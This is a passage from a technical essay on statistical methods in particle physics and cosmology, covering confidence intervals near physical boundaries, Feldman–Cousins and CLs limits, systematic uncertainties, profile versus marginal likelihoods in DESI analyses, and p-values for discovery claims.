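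A mass limit has no such population. In the late 1990s, the experiments at the LEP collider had not found the Higgs boson and jointly reported a lower bound on its mass of 77.5 GeV (billion electron volts) at 95 percent confidence. D'Agostini asked colleagues, including members of those experiments, what this meant. Most answered that if the Higgs boson existed, its mass was above the bound with 95 percent probability.

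He argued that the probability was much higher. The collider did not have enough energy to produce a Higgs boson more than a few GeV heavier than the bound. With a flat prior that stops at the heaviest mass the collider could produce, Bayes' theorem gives roughly the published bound. But the Higgs boson could have been heavier than that, and the data did not make such masses less credible. Suppose the collider's reach was 4 GeV above the bound and the prior is instead flat up to 300 GeV. The 5 percent probability below the bound under the first prior is then equivalent to at most 0.2 GeV of fully credible masses, compared with more than 220 GeV above the bound. The probability that the mass is above 77.5 GeV is therefore about 99.9 percent.

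That figure depends on the prior's upper end and on the prior being flat in the mass, so it is no more objective than other posterior probabilities. It does show that 95 percent was the wrong number for most people's beliefs. D'Agostini adds that physicists had published thousands of 95 percent lower bounds on the masses of new particles over the decades, and that none of these particles had turned up below its bound. This is consistent with the coverage guarantee, which applies to particles that exist and are light enough to produce, because many of these particles may not exist. CERN's physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, with a mass of 125 GeV.

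### Readings below zero

Confidence intervals attracted the most criticism for measurements near a physical boundary. Physicists can determine the square of a particle's mass by measuring its energy and momentum separately and subtracting the square of the momentum from the square of the energy. If the mass is small, errors can easily make the result negative. Cousins insists that nothing is wrong with such a reading, since only the parameter has to be positive. He also points out that this restriction belongs to the statistical model, not to a prior, because nobody could simulate how a detector responds to a particle of negative mass. Frequentists can therefore use it too.

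The standard upper limits nevertheless give unreasonable results here. In D'Agostini's example of a neutrino mass, an instrument with an error of 3.3 eV gave a reading of $-5.41$ eV. The classical 95 percent upper limit is $-5.41+1.645\times3.3=0.02$ eV, but nobody would believe that such an imprecise instrument had measured the mass to within 0.02 eV. The 90 percent limit is $-1.2$ eV, and no allowed mass is below that, so the confidence interval is empty.

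An empty interval does not violate the coverage guarantee. If the true mass is zero, 10 percent of experiments will produce an empty 90 percent interval, and the other 90 percent will produce one that contains zero. But a physicist who gets an empty interval knows that it has missed the true value. Feldman and Cousins, in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, describe publishing such a result as correct but "not very comforting". They trace the problem to a hidden link between estimating the mass and testing whether the model fits the data. An empty interval works like a failed test of fit, and the confidence level chosen for the interval also determines how strict that test is.

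### No events in KARMEN

The neutrino experiment KARMEN, in England, became the standard example for counts. The physicists expected 2.8 background events on average and observed none. If the signal would add $\mu$ events on average, the probability of this result is $e^{-(\mu+2.8)}$. The classical 90 percent upper limit is the signal for which the probability is 0.10:

$$e^{-(U+2.8)}=0.10\quad\Rightarrow\quad U=\ln 10-2.8=-0.50$$

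The interval is empty again. Even with no signal, the probability of observing no events is only 6 percent, so the method rejects every possible signal, including zero. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limit on the signal is 0.20 events. This may be worse than an empty interval, because a reader who did not know the count would think the experiment was very sensitive.

A Bayesian multiplies the same likelihood by a prior. The background contributes only a constant factor, $e^{-2.8}$, which cancels when the posterior is normalised. With a flat prior, the posterior is $e^{-\mu}$ and the 90 percent limit is 2.30, exactly as for an experiment without background. (A Jeffreys prior, which does depend on the background, gives 2.07.)

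The table compares these limits with those from two other methods. The last column gives the limits, in units of the standard deviation, for a Gaussian measurement two standard deviations below zero.

| Method | No background, no events | Background of 2.8, no events | Reading of $-2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical upper limit | 2.30 | empty ($-0.50$) | empty ($-0.72$) |
| Feldman–Cousins | 2.44 | about 1.1 | 0.40 |
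| Flat-prior Bayesian | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| CLs | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

### Flip-flopping and the Feldman–Cousins ordering

Feldman and Cousins wanted to eliminate empty intervals and the little-noticed mistake of choosing which kind of interval to report after seeing the data. In their example, Physicist X plans to publish an upper limit if his reading is less than three standard deviations above zero and a central interval otherwise. Each kind of interval has 90 percent coverage when a physicist always uses it, but X's procedure of switching between them does not have 90 percent coverage.

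Suppose the true value is 2, in units of the standard deviation. X's upper limit is his reading plus 1.28, so it is too low whenever the reading is below 0.72, which happens 10 percent of the time. His central interval starts 1.64 below the reading, so it excludes 2 whenever the reading exceeds 3.64, which happens another 5 percent of the time. His "90 percent" intervals therefore contain the true value only 85 percent of the time, and the same is true for any true value between 1.36 and 4.28. Feldman and Cousins call this policy "flip-flopping".

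Their solution is a different rule for building the acceptance intervals. For each possible signal $\mu$, they rank the possible counts $n$ by the ratio

$$R=\frac{P(n\mid\mu)}{P(n\mid\mu_{\text{best}})}$$

where $\mu_{\text{best}}$ is the signal, among those physically allowed, that makes the count most probable. They then accept counts in order of decreasing $R$ until the total probability reaches 90 percent. Their worked example has a background of 3.0 and a signal of 0.5. In order of decreasing $R$, the counts are:

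| Events | $R$ | Best allowed signal | Probability with best signal | Probability if $\mu=0.5$ | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.966 | 1 | 0.195 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 0.963 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.216 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.185 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 0.753 | 2 | 0.175 | 0.132 | 0.722 |
| 1 | 0.708 | 0 | 0.149 | 0.106 | 0.827 |
| 0 | 0.607 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.858 |
| 6 | 0.480 | 3 | 0.161 | 0.077 | 0.935 |
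| 7 | 0.259 | 4 | 0.149 | 0.039 | not needed |

The six highest-ranked counts have a total probability of 0.858, and adding the seventh brings it to 0.935, so the acceptance interval is 0 to 6 events. The classical upper-limit method would leave out a count of zero, which has a probability of only 3 percent. But no allowed signal gives zero events a probability above 5 percent, so zero events is weak evidence against a signal of 0.5, and the ordering includes it.

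The interval for a count of zero contains every signal whose acceptance interval includes zero. With a background of 2.5 it ends at 1.18, and with a background of 3.0 at 1.08, so KARMEN's limit is about 1.1. The intervals are never empty. They also change from upper limits to two-sided intervals as the data move away from zero, so the physicist doesn't have to choose between the two after seeing the data. For Gaussian readings near the boundary, the upper limit is looser, and a reading of exactly zero gives a 90 percent limit of 1.64 standard deviations instead of 1.28.

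The rule was not entirely new. Cousins recounts that Feldman found their ordering in a standard textbook's chapter on hypothesis tests just before the paper went to print. An ordering used for tests also applies to intervals, because a confidence interval contains exactly the values that a corresponding hypothesis test would not reject.

### CLs

Physicists at LEP took another approach, known as CLs. They calculate the classical probability of seeing as few events as they did, or fewer, if the signal exists, and divide it by the same probability without the signal. They exclude a signal at 90 percent confidence only if the ratio is below 0.10. For KARMEN the ratio is

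$$\frac{e^{-(\mu+2.8)}}{e^{-2.8}}=e^{-\mu}$$

and the limit is 2.30.

The division protects against excluding a signal that the experiment could not have detected. KARMEN could not detect a signal of 0.01 events, for example, yet the classical method rejects it whenever the background produces no events. A count of zero is almost as improbable without the signal as with it, so the CLs ratio is close to 1 and the signal is not excluded.

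The agreement with the flat-prior limit is no coincidence. For any count $n$ and background $b$, repeated integration by parts gives

$$\int_U^\infty\frac{(\mu+b)^n e^{-(\mu+b)}}{n!}\,d\mu=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{(U+b)^k e^{-(U+b)}}{k!}$$

The right-hand side is the probability of $n$ or fewer events if the signal is $U$. Dividing it by its value at $U=0$ gives the CLs ratio. Dividing the left-hand side by its value at $U=0$ gives the posterior probability, under a flat prior, that the signal exceeds $U$. Setting either quantity to 0.10 gives the same limit. The two methods also agree for Gaussian readings near a boundary, but they can differ in more complicated problems.

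Cousins knows of no established foundation for CLs in the statistics literature, where statisticians would normally keep the two probabilities separate. CLs limits also have more coverage than stated. With KARMEN's background, the 90 percent limit is never below 2.30 events, so it never excludes a true signal of 2 events, and the coverage there is 100 percent. The extra coverage means fewer true signals are wrongly excluded, but the method also excludes fewer false ones. Feldman and Cousins argue that a physicist who wants more than 90 percent coverage should choose a higher confidence level.

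The flat-prior limit has the same excess coverage. Particle physicists usually choose the flat prior for its frequentist properties, but a subjective Bayesian can defend 2.30 as the right limit for someone who considers all small signals about equally credible.

### A worse background and a tighter limit

The most persistent objection to Feldman–Cousins intervals concerns two laboratories that both observe no events. One has excellent shielding, expects no background, and reports an upper limit of 2.44 signal events. The other expects 3 background events and reports an upper limit of 1.08. The laboratory with worse shielding therefore reports the stricter limit, and seems to benefit from expecting background events that did not occur.

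Feldman and Cousins reply that the objection treats the limit as a statement about how probable different signals are, given the data. A confidence interval depends only on how probable the data are, given a signal, and detecting no events is less probable when there is more background. Poor shielding also doesn't help on average. If there is no signal, the well-shielded laboratory always reports 2.44, while the other usually detects some background events and reports an average limit of 4.4. They call this average the "sensitivity" and recommend publishing it beside the limit whenever an experiment detects fewer events than expected from background. With 2 events and an expected background of 3.5, for instance, the limit is 2.7 and the sensitivity is 4.6.

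The reply is right about coverage but doesn't fully answer the objection. When a detector records nothing, the physicist knows there were no signal or background events, so the expected background has no bearing on the signal. The two laboratories have the same evidence, and their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. Whether they must therefore report the same conclusion depends on the likelihood principle, which frequentist methods violate. Publishing the sensitivity warns readers that the low limit is partly due to luck, but doesn't tell them how much to discount it.

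### What experiments use

The Particle Data Group's review recommended flat-prior limits in 1996 and Feldman–Cousins intervals in 1998. D'Agostini complained that one or two people had in effect used the group's authority to promote a paper by their friends, and that the paper had appeared in a physics journal instead of a statistics journal. Cousins instead attributes the quick acceptance to the discovery of the same ordering in a respected textbook, which gave the proposal the support of the statistics literature. By 2002 the review had settled on three methods (Bayesian limits, CLs and Feldman–Cousins), and it still listed all three in 2018.

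Physicists in ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, could not agree on a method for upper limits, and in 2010 the experiments' physics coordinators decided that most analyses should use CLs. Some physicists strongly opposed Feldman–Cousins because it can give a two-sided interval that excludes zero when they want only an upper limit. However, excluding zero at 90 percent confidence does not commit anyone to claiming a discovery. Cousins reported in 2018 that a few analyses had begun to use Feldman–Cousins.

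*On Focusing Statistical Power for Searches and Measurements in Particle Physics* (Carzon, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) still describes CLs as widely used, and proposes a method that uses a Bayesian prior but keeps frequentist coverage. No ordering is best at rejecting every wrong value, so a physicist's choice of ordering determines where the method will be most sensitive. The proposed method makes this choice explicit by replacing the best-fit likelihood in the Feldman–Cousins ratio with the likelihood averaged over possible signals, weighted towards the ones that interest physicists most. It then uses Neyman's construction to build the acceptance intervals, so the coverage is correct even if the weights are badly chosen.

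In simulated data on Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons, this method made the typical 68 percent interval 13 percent shorter than the usual one when the signal had the strength predicted by the Standard Model. Weights concentrated more narrowly around that strength made it 21 percent shorter. The gains are smaller at 95 percent confidence, and the method loses power for signals far from the favoured region.

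The choice of method can change an upper limit considerably, as it did for the neutrino mass. The KATRIN experiment in Karlsruhe measures the energies of electrons from tritium decay, and these energies depend slightly on the square of the neutrino's mass. *Direct neutrino-mass measurement based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (2024) reported a slightly negative best fit for the squared mass. The Feldman–Cousins method gave an upper limit of 0.31 eV at 90 percent confidence. The collaboration reported this limit for completeness but chose 0.45 eV as its main result, using a construction by Alexey Lokhov and Fyodor Tkachov. The two limits differ by about a factor of two in the squared mass, which is the quantity the experiment measures.

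The Lokhov–Tkachov construction gives the same upper limit, equal to the experiment's sensitivity, for every negative best fit. A negative best fit therefore cannot make the experiment look more precise than it is. For positive best fits, the upper limit is the same as in the Feldman–Cousins method, but the lower limit can be higher. Low best-fit values no longer exclude small masses, so high ones can exclude them more often while the coverage stays at 90 percent. KATRIN's use of this construction avoids the main objection to Feldman–Cousins, but discards any information in how far below zero the best fit was.

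### The relative-belief proposal

In *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (June 2026), the statisticians Evans and Zheng propose a different replacement for Feldman–Cousins intervals. They start from the principle that data are evidence for a statement if they raise its probability, and evidence against it if they lower it. They define the relative belief ratio of a signal as its posterior density divided by its prior density. Their "plausible interval" contains every signal whose ratio is greater than 1. By Bayes' theorem, these are the signals under which the observed data were more probable than they were on average over the prior.

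The method requires a prior with a finite total area. In one example, Evans and Zheng use a prior that falls off exponentially and gives a 95 percent probability to signals below 10 events. For KARMEN, this prior gives a ratio of $4.33\,e^{-\mu}$, which is greater than 1 for signals below 1.47. That interval has a posterior probability of 85 percent. The background cancels, so both laboratories, having seen no events, would report the same interval.

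Evans and Zheng object that Feldman–Cousins intervals can exclude a value while including another that fits the data less well. For a Gaussian reading of 1.70 standard deviations, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.06 to 3.66. It excludes 0.05, even though the reading is about 1.7 times as probable under 0.05 as under 3.66. This is a defect in an interval meant to summarise evidence, but Feldman–Cousins intervals are designed for coverage, and Evans and Zheng acknowledge that confidence was never meant to measure evidence.

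Their numerical comparison is less convincing. They simulate ten runs with a background of 1 and a signal of 5 per run, and obtain 57 events in total. The plausible interval for the signal is 3.33 to 6.34, and they give the Feldman–Cousins interval with the same coverage, about 90 percent, as 3.50 to 5.13. The upper end must be a mistake. A signal of 5.5 would produce 65 events on average, and 57 or fewer about 18 percent of the time, so the Feldman–Cousins method could not exclude it. The interval should end near 6.0, making it similar to the plausible interval but slightly shorter.

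The plausible interval also depends on how vague the prior is. If the KARMEN prior gave a 95 percent probability to signals below 100 events instead of 10, the interval would end at 3.5 instead of 1.47. Evans and Zheng recommend checking whether the data conflict with the prior, but a count of zero is compatible with both priors. A physicist also cannot choose the coverage freely. In their example with a background of 1, the guaranteed coverage is only 70 percent for a single run, and it takes ten runs to reach 90 percent.

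## Systematic uncertainties and other unknowns in the model

All of KARMEN's upper limits assumed that background processes would produce exactly 2.8 events on average. Physicists have to estimate this average, and the estimate may be wrong. A nuisance parameter is an unknown that affects the data but is not the quantity of interest. Examples include background rates, detector efficiencies, energy calibrations and theoretical inputs such as an approximately calculated reaction rate. Physicists usually call the uncertainty from nuisance parameters systematic, and the uncertainty from random scatter statistical.

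### An error that repetition does not vary

Suppose a detector measures a particle's mass as 100.0 GeV with a statistical error of 0.3 GeV, but its energy scale may be off by about 0.4 percent. If the scale is 0.4 percent too high, every repetition of the experiment will tend to give a mass 0.4 GeV too high. A hundred times as much data would shrink the statistical error to 0.03 GeV but would not change the shift. A frequentist cannot assign a probability to the size of the shift, because it is the same in every repetition.

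A frequentist can sometimes handle a systematic uncertainty by counting the calibration as part of the experiment. If the detector was calibrated with, perhaps, a beam of electrons of known energy, he can imagine repeating that calibration too. The calibration reading then varies between repetitions and counts as data with its own likelihood. Theoretical inputs are harder to treat this way. Theorists often calculate a rate by leaving out terms they expect to be small, and the value of those terms does not change when the experiment is repeated.

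### Judgement expressed as probability

D'Agostini complained in 1998 that conventional statistics had no consistent theory of systematic errors. Physicists usually add independent systematic errors in quadrature, so that 0.3 and 0.4 GeV make 0.5 GeV. The rule comes from a theorem about variances. If a result depends on several independent inputs, its variance is approximately the sum of the inputs' variances, each multiplied by the square of the rate at which the result changes with that input. But the theorem applies to random variables, and frequentists don't consider an unknown calibration constant a random variable. D'Agostini suspected that physicists use the rule mainly because they are reluctant to add dozens of errors directly, as an older rule required. Twenty errors of 0.1 GeV make about 0.45 GeV when added in quadrature and 2 GeV when added directly.

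The International Organization for Standardization's *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* takes a different approach. According to D'Agostini, the Guide treats all contributions to an uncertainty as probabilistic and acknowledges that this involves subjective probability. Its "type B" uncertainties come from judgement based on information such as specifications and past experience, not from the scatter of repeated readings. For example, a physicist may know only that an energy scale is right to within 0.7 percent. If she finds every value in that range equally credible, her standard deviation is $0.7/\sqrt3$, or 0.4 percent.

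D'Agostini considers this the correct meaning of a systematic error. If all the inputs have standard deviations that describe beliefs, the quadrature rule applies to them. He points out that physicists often use "systematic error" for something else, such as the largest conceivable deviation, the effect of changing a selection cut by 50 percent, or the difference between the results of two assumptions. Adding such numbers in quadrature has no clear meaning. At the time, he said, particle physicists did not yet know the Guide.

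### Averaging and re-fitting

Physicists have two main ways to remove a nuisance parameter $\nu$ from a result about the parameter of interest $\mu$. Bayesians average over it, which they call marginalising:

$$p(\mu\mid d)\propto\int\mathcal{L}(\mu,\nu)\,p(\mu,\nu)\,d\nu$$

Frequentists usually re-fit it instead. For each value of $\mu$ they choose the $\nu$ that makes the data most probable, which gives the profile likelihood:

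$$\mathcal{L}_p(\mu)=\max_\nu\,\mathcal{L}(\mu,\nu)$$

The approximate 68 percent confidence interval contains every $\mu$ for which $-2\ln[\mathcal{L}_p(\mu)/\mathcal{L}_{\max}]$ is at most 1, where $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$ is the highest likelihood over all parameter values. Wilks's theorem justifies this cutoff for large data sets, under certain conditions.

The two methods agree for the particle's mass $m$. If $z$ is the unknown shift in GeV, the likelihood, including the calibration, is

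$$\mathcal{L}(m,z)\propto\exp\left[-\frac{(100.0-m-z)^2}{2\,(0.3)^2}-\frac{z^2}{2\,(0.4)^2}\right]$$

A Bayesian can treat the second term as a prior for the shift, and a frequentist can treat it as the likelihood of the calibration reading. To test a mass of 99.5 GeV, the frequentist must explain an excess of 0.5 GeV. In the best fit, 0.32 GeV of it comes from miscalibration and 0.18 GeV from random scatter, which puts 99.5 GeV at the edge of the 68 percent interval. The Bayesian averages over $z$ with a flat prior for the mass and also gets $100.0\pm0.5$ GeV.

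### Four events and a control region

The details matter more when counts are small. Suppose a physicist counts 4 events in a signal region, where a new particle would show up. She also counts 5 in a control region, where the particle cannot appear but background processes produce, on average, five times as many events as in the signal region. Her best estimate of the background in the signal region is therefore 1.0 events, and she wants to know whether all 4 events could be background.

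If the background were exactly 1.0, the Poisson formula would give a probability of 0.019 for four or more events. But a count of 5 could easily come from an average of 3 or 8 in the control region, which would mean a background of 0.6 or 1.6.

An exact frequentist test avoids the problem by looking only at how the nine events divide, as the prediction intervals for counts did. If all are background, each has a probability of 1/6 of falling in the signal region. The p-value is the probability that at least four of them do:

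$$p=\sum_{j=4}^{9}\frac{9!}{j!\,(9-j)!}\left(\frac16\right)^j\left(\frac56\right)^{9-j}=0.048$$

A Bayesian can instead start from a flat prior for the background $b$, update it with the control count, and average the Poisson probability of four or more events over the posterior. The result is again 0.048. *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, by Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, proves that the two methods always agree in this kind of problem.

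The reason becomes clear if one imagines the events arriving one at a time. Averaging over $b$ gives the count prediction formula for unequal runs, in which the probability of $j$ events in the signal region is

$$P(j)=\frac{(j+5)!}{j!\,5!}\left(\frac16\right)^j\left(\frac56\right)^6$$

This is also the probability that exactly $j$ signal-region events arrive before the sixth control event. At least four arrive before it if and only if at least four of the first nine events are in the signal region. The Bayesian calculates the probability of the first statement and the frequentist that of the second, so their results agree. This agreement depends on the flat prior, and a prior proportional to $1/b$ would give a Bayesian probability of 0.031.

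Re-fitting the background gives 0.026. The table also compares each method's false alarm rate for a true background of 1.0 and no signal. The threshold is a p-value of 0.00135, or 3 sigma, so an accurate method would raise a false alarm in 0.135 percent of experiments.

| Treatment of the background | p-value for 4 and 5 events | False alarms at 3 sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at its estimate | 0.019 | 0.93% |
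| Re-fitted (profiled) | 0.026 | 0.17% |
| Exact test, or averaged with a flat prior | 0.048 | 0.04% |

Ignoring the uncertainty produces about seven times as many false alarms as intended. Almost half of them come from experiments with an empty control region, where the estimated background is zero and a single event seems to prove there is a signal. The exact test produces too few false alarms because counts are whole numbers, so it is also less likely to detect a weak signal. Re-fitting comes closest to the intended rate here, although Wilks's theorem does not strictly apply to such small counts.

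### Hybrid methods

The Bayesian calculation above is really a hybrid, since it averages a frequentist p-value over a degree of belief about the background:

$$p=\int P(n\ge 4\mid b)\,p(b)\,db$$

Cousins and Virgil Highland recommended a method of this kind in 1992 for upper limits with an uncertain efficiency or other normalisation. It is attractive mainly because a physicist can average over almost any uncertainty that she can describe by a probability distribution, including a type B one, whereas exact frequentist methods do not exist for most problems with systematic uncertainties. Early studies also found that such methods are usually conservative at low significance.

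Strict frequentists object to assigning a probability distribution to a fixed background rate, and strict Bayesians see no reason to include the probability of counts that nobody observed. Cousins and colleagues set these foundational questions aside and judge the methods by their results. They argue that anyone who reports a p-value is making a frequentist claim, so the rate of false alarms should match the p-value.

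By this standard, the hybrid with a flat prior and a Poisson control count is safe, because it reproduces the exact test. The most common version in particle physics uses a Gaussian for the background instead. In the example, a Gaussian of $1.0\pm0.45$, cut off at zero, gives a p-value of 0.031. Cousins and colleagues found that this version always gave a higher significance than the exact test, because the Gaussian puts too little weight on large backgrounds. Kyle Cranmer had already warned that hybrid methods could grossly overstate a significance of 5 sigma.

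As a rule of thumb, Cousins and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian version is unreliable for claims above about $1/f$ sigma, where $f$ is the relative uncertainty in the background. For a 25 percent uncertainty, the threshold is about 4 sigma. A claim above that relies on the Gaussian's upper tail at a distance from the mean where the lower tail has already reached negative backgrounds, so the Gaussian is almost certainly the wrong shape.

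### Errors on errors

A physicist's estimate of a systematic error may itself be wrong when it is based on judgement. She might assign an energy scale an uncertainty of 0.4 percent when the correct value is 0.3 or 0.6 percent. In 2018 Glen Cowan proposed a way to include this uncertainty in a frequentist analysis. He treats the true variance of a systematic effect as another nuisance parameter and the physicist's estimate $s^2$ as a gamma-distributed measurement of it. The physicist supplies $r$, the relative uncertainty on her error estimate.

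With a fixed error, a shift of $z$ adds $z^2/s^2$ to $-2\ln\mathcal{L}$. Re-fitting the variance replaces this penalty by

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{2r^2}\right)\ln\left(1+2r^2\,\frac{z^2}{s^2}\right)$$

For small $r$ the two penalties are nearly equal. If the errors are uncertain by 30 percent, a shift of three times the estimated error is penalized by 6.3 instead of 9, so large shifts become more believable.

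Cowan's method, which treats the sizes of systematic errors as uncertain, makes the most difference when measurements disagree. Suppose two laboratories measure the same quantity, each with a systematic error of 1. The standard average has an error of 0.71 whether their results differ by 1 or by 4. If the systematic errors are themselves uncertain by 30 percent ($r = 0.3$), Cowan's method still gives 0.71 in the first case but 1.62 in the second, because the disagreement suggests that at least one laboratory underestimated its error. The physicist still has to choose $r$ by judgement, and the cutoffs from Wilks's theorem become less accurate as $r$ grows.

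### When averaging moves the answer

Averaging and re-fitting can disagree badly when the data say little about the nuisance parameters. Ganguly, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Baryonic feedback and intrinsic alignments in profile*, write the relation between the two methods, for flat priors, as

$$p(\mu\mid d)\propto\mathcal{L}_p(\mu)\,V(\mu),\qquad V(\mu)=\int\frac{\mathcal{L}(\mu,\nu)}{\mathcal{L}_p(\mu)}\,d\nu$$

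where $V(\mu)$ is the volume of nuisance-parameter values that fit the data well for a given $\mu$. If the volume is the same for every $\mu$, as it was for the particle's mass, the methods agree. Otherwise averaging pulls the result towards values of $\mu$ with a large volume. Cosmologists call this a prior-volume effect or projection effect.

Suppose $\mu$ can only be A or B. A gives the best fit, but only if a nuisance parameter lies in a range of width 1. B's best fit has 60 percent of that likelihood, but its likelihood stays near that level over a range of width 5. Re-fitting the nuisance parameter for each value of $\mu$ favours A by 1 to 0.6, while averaging over it favours B by 3 to 1.

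A Bayesian who really finds all values of the nuisance parameter equally credible should prefer B, because A requires a coincidence. Herold, Ferreira and Heinrich (2024), in *Profile Likelihoods in Cosmology*, accept that re-fitting can favour such "fine-tuned" explanations. But cosmologists often choose flat priors by convention, and the volume then reflects that convention as much as their knowledge.

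Herold and colleagues also tested whether re-fitting achieves its stated coverage. They simulated data from the Planck satellite, which mapped the cosmic microwave background. For the universe's expansion rate in the standard cosmological model, the simulations agreed with Wilks's theorem. On the real data, re-fitting gave $67.42\pm0.54$ kilometres per second per megaparsec, and averaging gave 67.37 with almost the same uncertainty.

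Herold and colleagues applied the Feldman–Cousins correction to the sum of the neutrino masses because many simulated best fits were at zero. With Planck data, the 95 percent upper limit was 0.18 eV when the other parameters were re-fitted and 0.25 eV when they were averaged over. Adding data from earlier galaxy surveys lowered these limits to 0.11 and 0.12 eV, respectively.

The theorem failed for a model in which the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, $w_0$, could differ from $-1$. In the simulations, the correct cutoff for a 68 percent interval was about 0.68 instead of 1. Yet the profile from the real data looked like a parabola near its minimum, as it would for a Gaussian likelihood. Herold and colleagues warn that a parabolic profile does not guarantee correct coverage, because coverage also depends on the data that other repetitions of the experiment would have produced.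 They recommend a full Neyman construction in such cases, although it required too much computation for them to carry one out.

### The DESI clustering analysis

Projection effects were much larger in DESI's first data release. *Frequentist Cosmological Constraints from Full-Shape Clustering Measurements in DESI DR1* (Morawetz, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-fits a model in which dark energy can change with time. The parameter $w_0$ is the present ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, and $w_a$ describes how that ratio changes. Constant dark energy has $w_0=-1$ and $w_a=0$. The model also needs many nuisance parameters to describe how galaxies trace the underlying matter, many of which the data constrain only weakly.

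Bonici, Paradiso and colleagues later tried averaging with a different prior in *Alleviating prior dependencies for DESI DR1 clustering fits through reparameterization* (2026). The table gives each method's values of $w_0$ and $w_a$, in that order.

| Data | Re-fitted | Averaged, standard priors | Averaged, with Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESI with weak outside constraints | $-0.16$, $-3.0$ | $-1.53$, $1.02$ | $-0.48$, $-1.66$ |
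| DESI and microwave background | $-0.42$, $-1.97$ | $-1.34$, $0.43$ | $-0.46$, $-1.78$ |
| DESI, microwave background and supernovae | $-0.72$, $-1.15$ | $-0.76$, $-1.01$ | $-0.73$, $-1.04$ |

In the first row, the re-fitted values differ from the averages under standard priors by 6.3 and 6.6 posterior standard deviations. Both methods used the same data, so a measurement error does not explain the difference. Most of it came from averaging, since the most probable point of the full Bayesian posterior, at $-0.12$ and $-2.94$, was close to the re-fitted values. Supernovae constrain the expansion history well enough to bring the two methods' results close together. In the standard cosmological model, the results differed by less than one standard deviation even without supernovae.

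The re-fitted result still depends on some assumptions. The best value of $w_a$ in the first row, $-3.0$, is the lowest that the DESI model allowed, so a wider range could have changed the best fit and the interval.

Morawetz and colleagues could not assume correct coverage, because some of their likelihoods were far from Gaussian. They tested it with 100 simulated data sets for one combination of data and parameters with strong prior effects, and found coverage statistically consistent with the intended levels. This is reassuring, but with 100 simulations an estimated coverage of 68 percent has a statistical error of almost 5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a true coverage of 62 percent. The simulations also assumed the standard model with constant dark energy, and coverage could differ near the best fit, where $w_0$ and $w_a$ are far from their values in that model.

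### Changing the prior instead

Bonici and colleagues kept the Bayesian method but multiplied the standard priors by a Jeffreys prior for the nuisance parameters. This largely removed the shift, for a reason that the volume formula makes clear. If the likelihood is roughly Gaussian in $k$ nuisance parameters with Fisher information matrix $I(\mu)$, the volume is

$$V(\mu)\approx\frac{(2\pi)^{k/2}}{\sqrt{\det I(\mu)}}$$

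The Jeffreys prior is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(\mu)}$, so it cancels the volume and leaves approximately the profile likelihood, multiplied by the other priors. The agreement with the frequentist result therefore comes largely from the choice of prior and provides little independent confirmation. Like the Jeffreys prior for a count, this prior depends on the experiment, so it changes when physicists combine different data.

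Another option is to base the priors on nuisance parameters on simulations of how galaxies populate clumps of dark matter. Bonici and colleagues found that such priors gave similar central values and tighter intervals. These priors contain real astrophysical information, but if the simulations are wrong, the result may be precise but inaccurate.

More informative data can reduce the problem under either approach. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, which adds measurements of how galaxies cluster in threes, reports likelihood profiles that agree with its Bayesian results.

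Ganguly and colleagues found the same problem in data from the Dark Energy Survey, which measures how matter distorts the images of distant galaxies. Gas driven out by black holes smooths the distribution of matter, so strong clustering with strong gas flows can produce the same distortions as weak clustering with weak flows. When they re-fitted the strength of the flows, the upper end of the 68 percent interval for clustering depended on the strongest flows they had allowed. Adding information from the microwave background removed this ambiguity, and the profiles and posteriors then agreed.

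## P-values and claims of discovery

A physicist who counts 4 events where she expects about 1 from background may have found a new particle. Her exact test, which allows for uncertainty in the background, gives a p-value of 0.048. Particle physicists would not announce a discovery on that evidence, because by convention they wait for a p-value below about 3 in 10 million, a threshold they call 5 sigma.

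### From counts to sigmas

To calculate a p-value, a physicist chooses a number that summarises the data and tends to be larger when there is a signal. It can be the count itself, or a likelihood ratio that compares the fits with and without a signal. She then works out how this number would vary if the null hypothesis were true, meaning that there is no new effect. The p-value is the probability that it would be at least as extreme as the value she observed. The 1.4 percent probability of three or more imitation cosmic-ray showers in a year, when the average is 0.5, is a p-value:

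$$p=1-e^{-0.5}\left(1+0.5+\frac{0.5^2}{2}\right)=0.014$$

Physicists usually convert p-values into sigmas with $Z=\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a Gaussian variable lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. A p-value of 0.014 is 2.2 sigma. Cousins stresses that this only changes the units and does not assume that the data are Gaussian. He often hears statisticians wonder whether it does, so he thinks the conversion can do more harm than good outside particle physics.

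A physicist who decides in advance to reject the null hypothesis at the 1 percent level will wrongly reject it in 1 percent of the experiments where it is true. A p-value is not the error rate of the experiment that produced it, because it is calculated from the data and not chosen in advance. A p-value of 0.014 means that 1.4 percent is the strictest level at which she could have rejected the null hypothesis.

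### Improbable data and improbable hypotheses

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Probably a discovery* (D'Agostini, 2011) gives the example of a free neutron, which has only a 3 in 10,000 chance of surviving for two hours. A physicist who sees one decay after that time has no reason to think it abnormal, because she has no better explanation than luck.

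When there is another explanation, its prior probability matters, just as the purity of a sample of tagged jets depends on how common b-jets are. D'Agostini's *From Observations to Hypotheses* gives the example of an HIV test that detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 0.2 percent of healthy people. If 1 person in 600 is infected, a randomly chosen person who tests positive has about a 45 percent probability of being infected, not 99.8 percent.

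The same arithmetic applies to searches for new particles. Suppose that 1 search in 1,000 is looking for something that exists, and that physicists detect a real effect half the time. In a million searches they would get these results:

| Threshold | p-value | Real effects detected | False alarms | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 0.023 | 500 | 22,700 | 98% |
| 3 sigma | 0.00135 | 500 | 1,349 | 73% |
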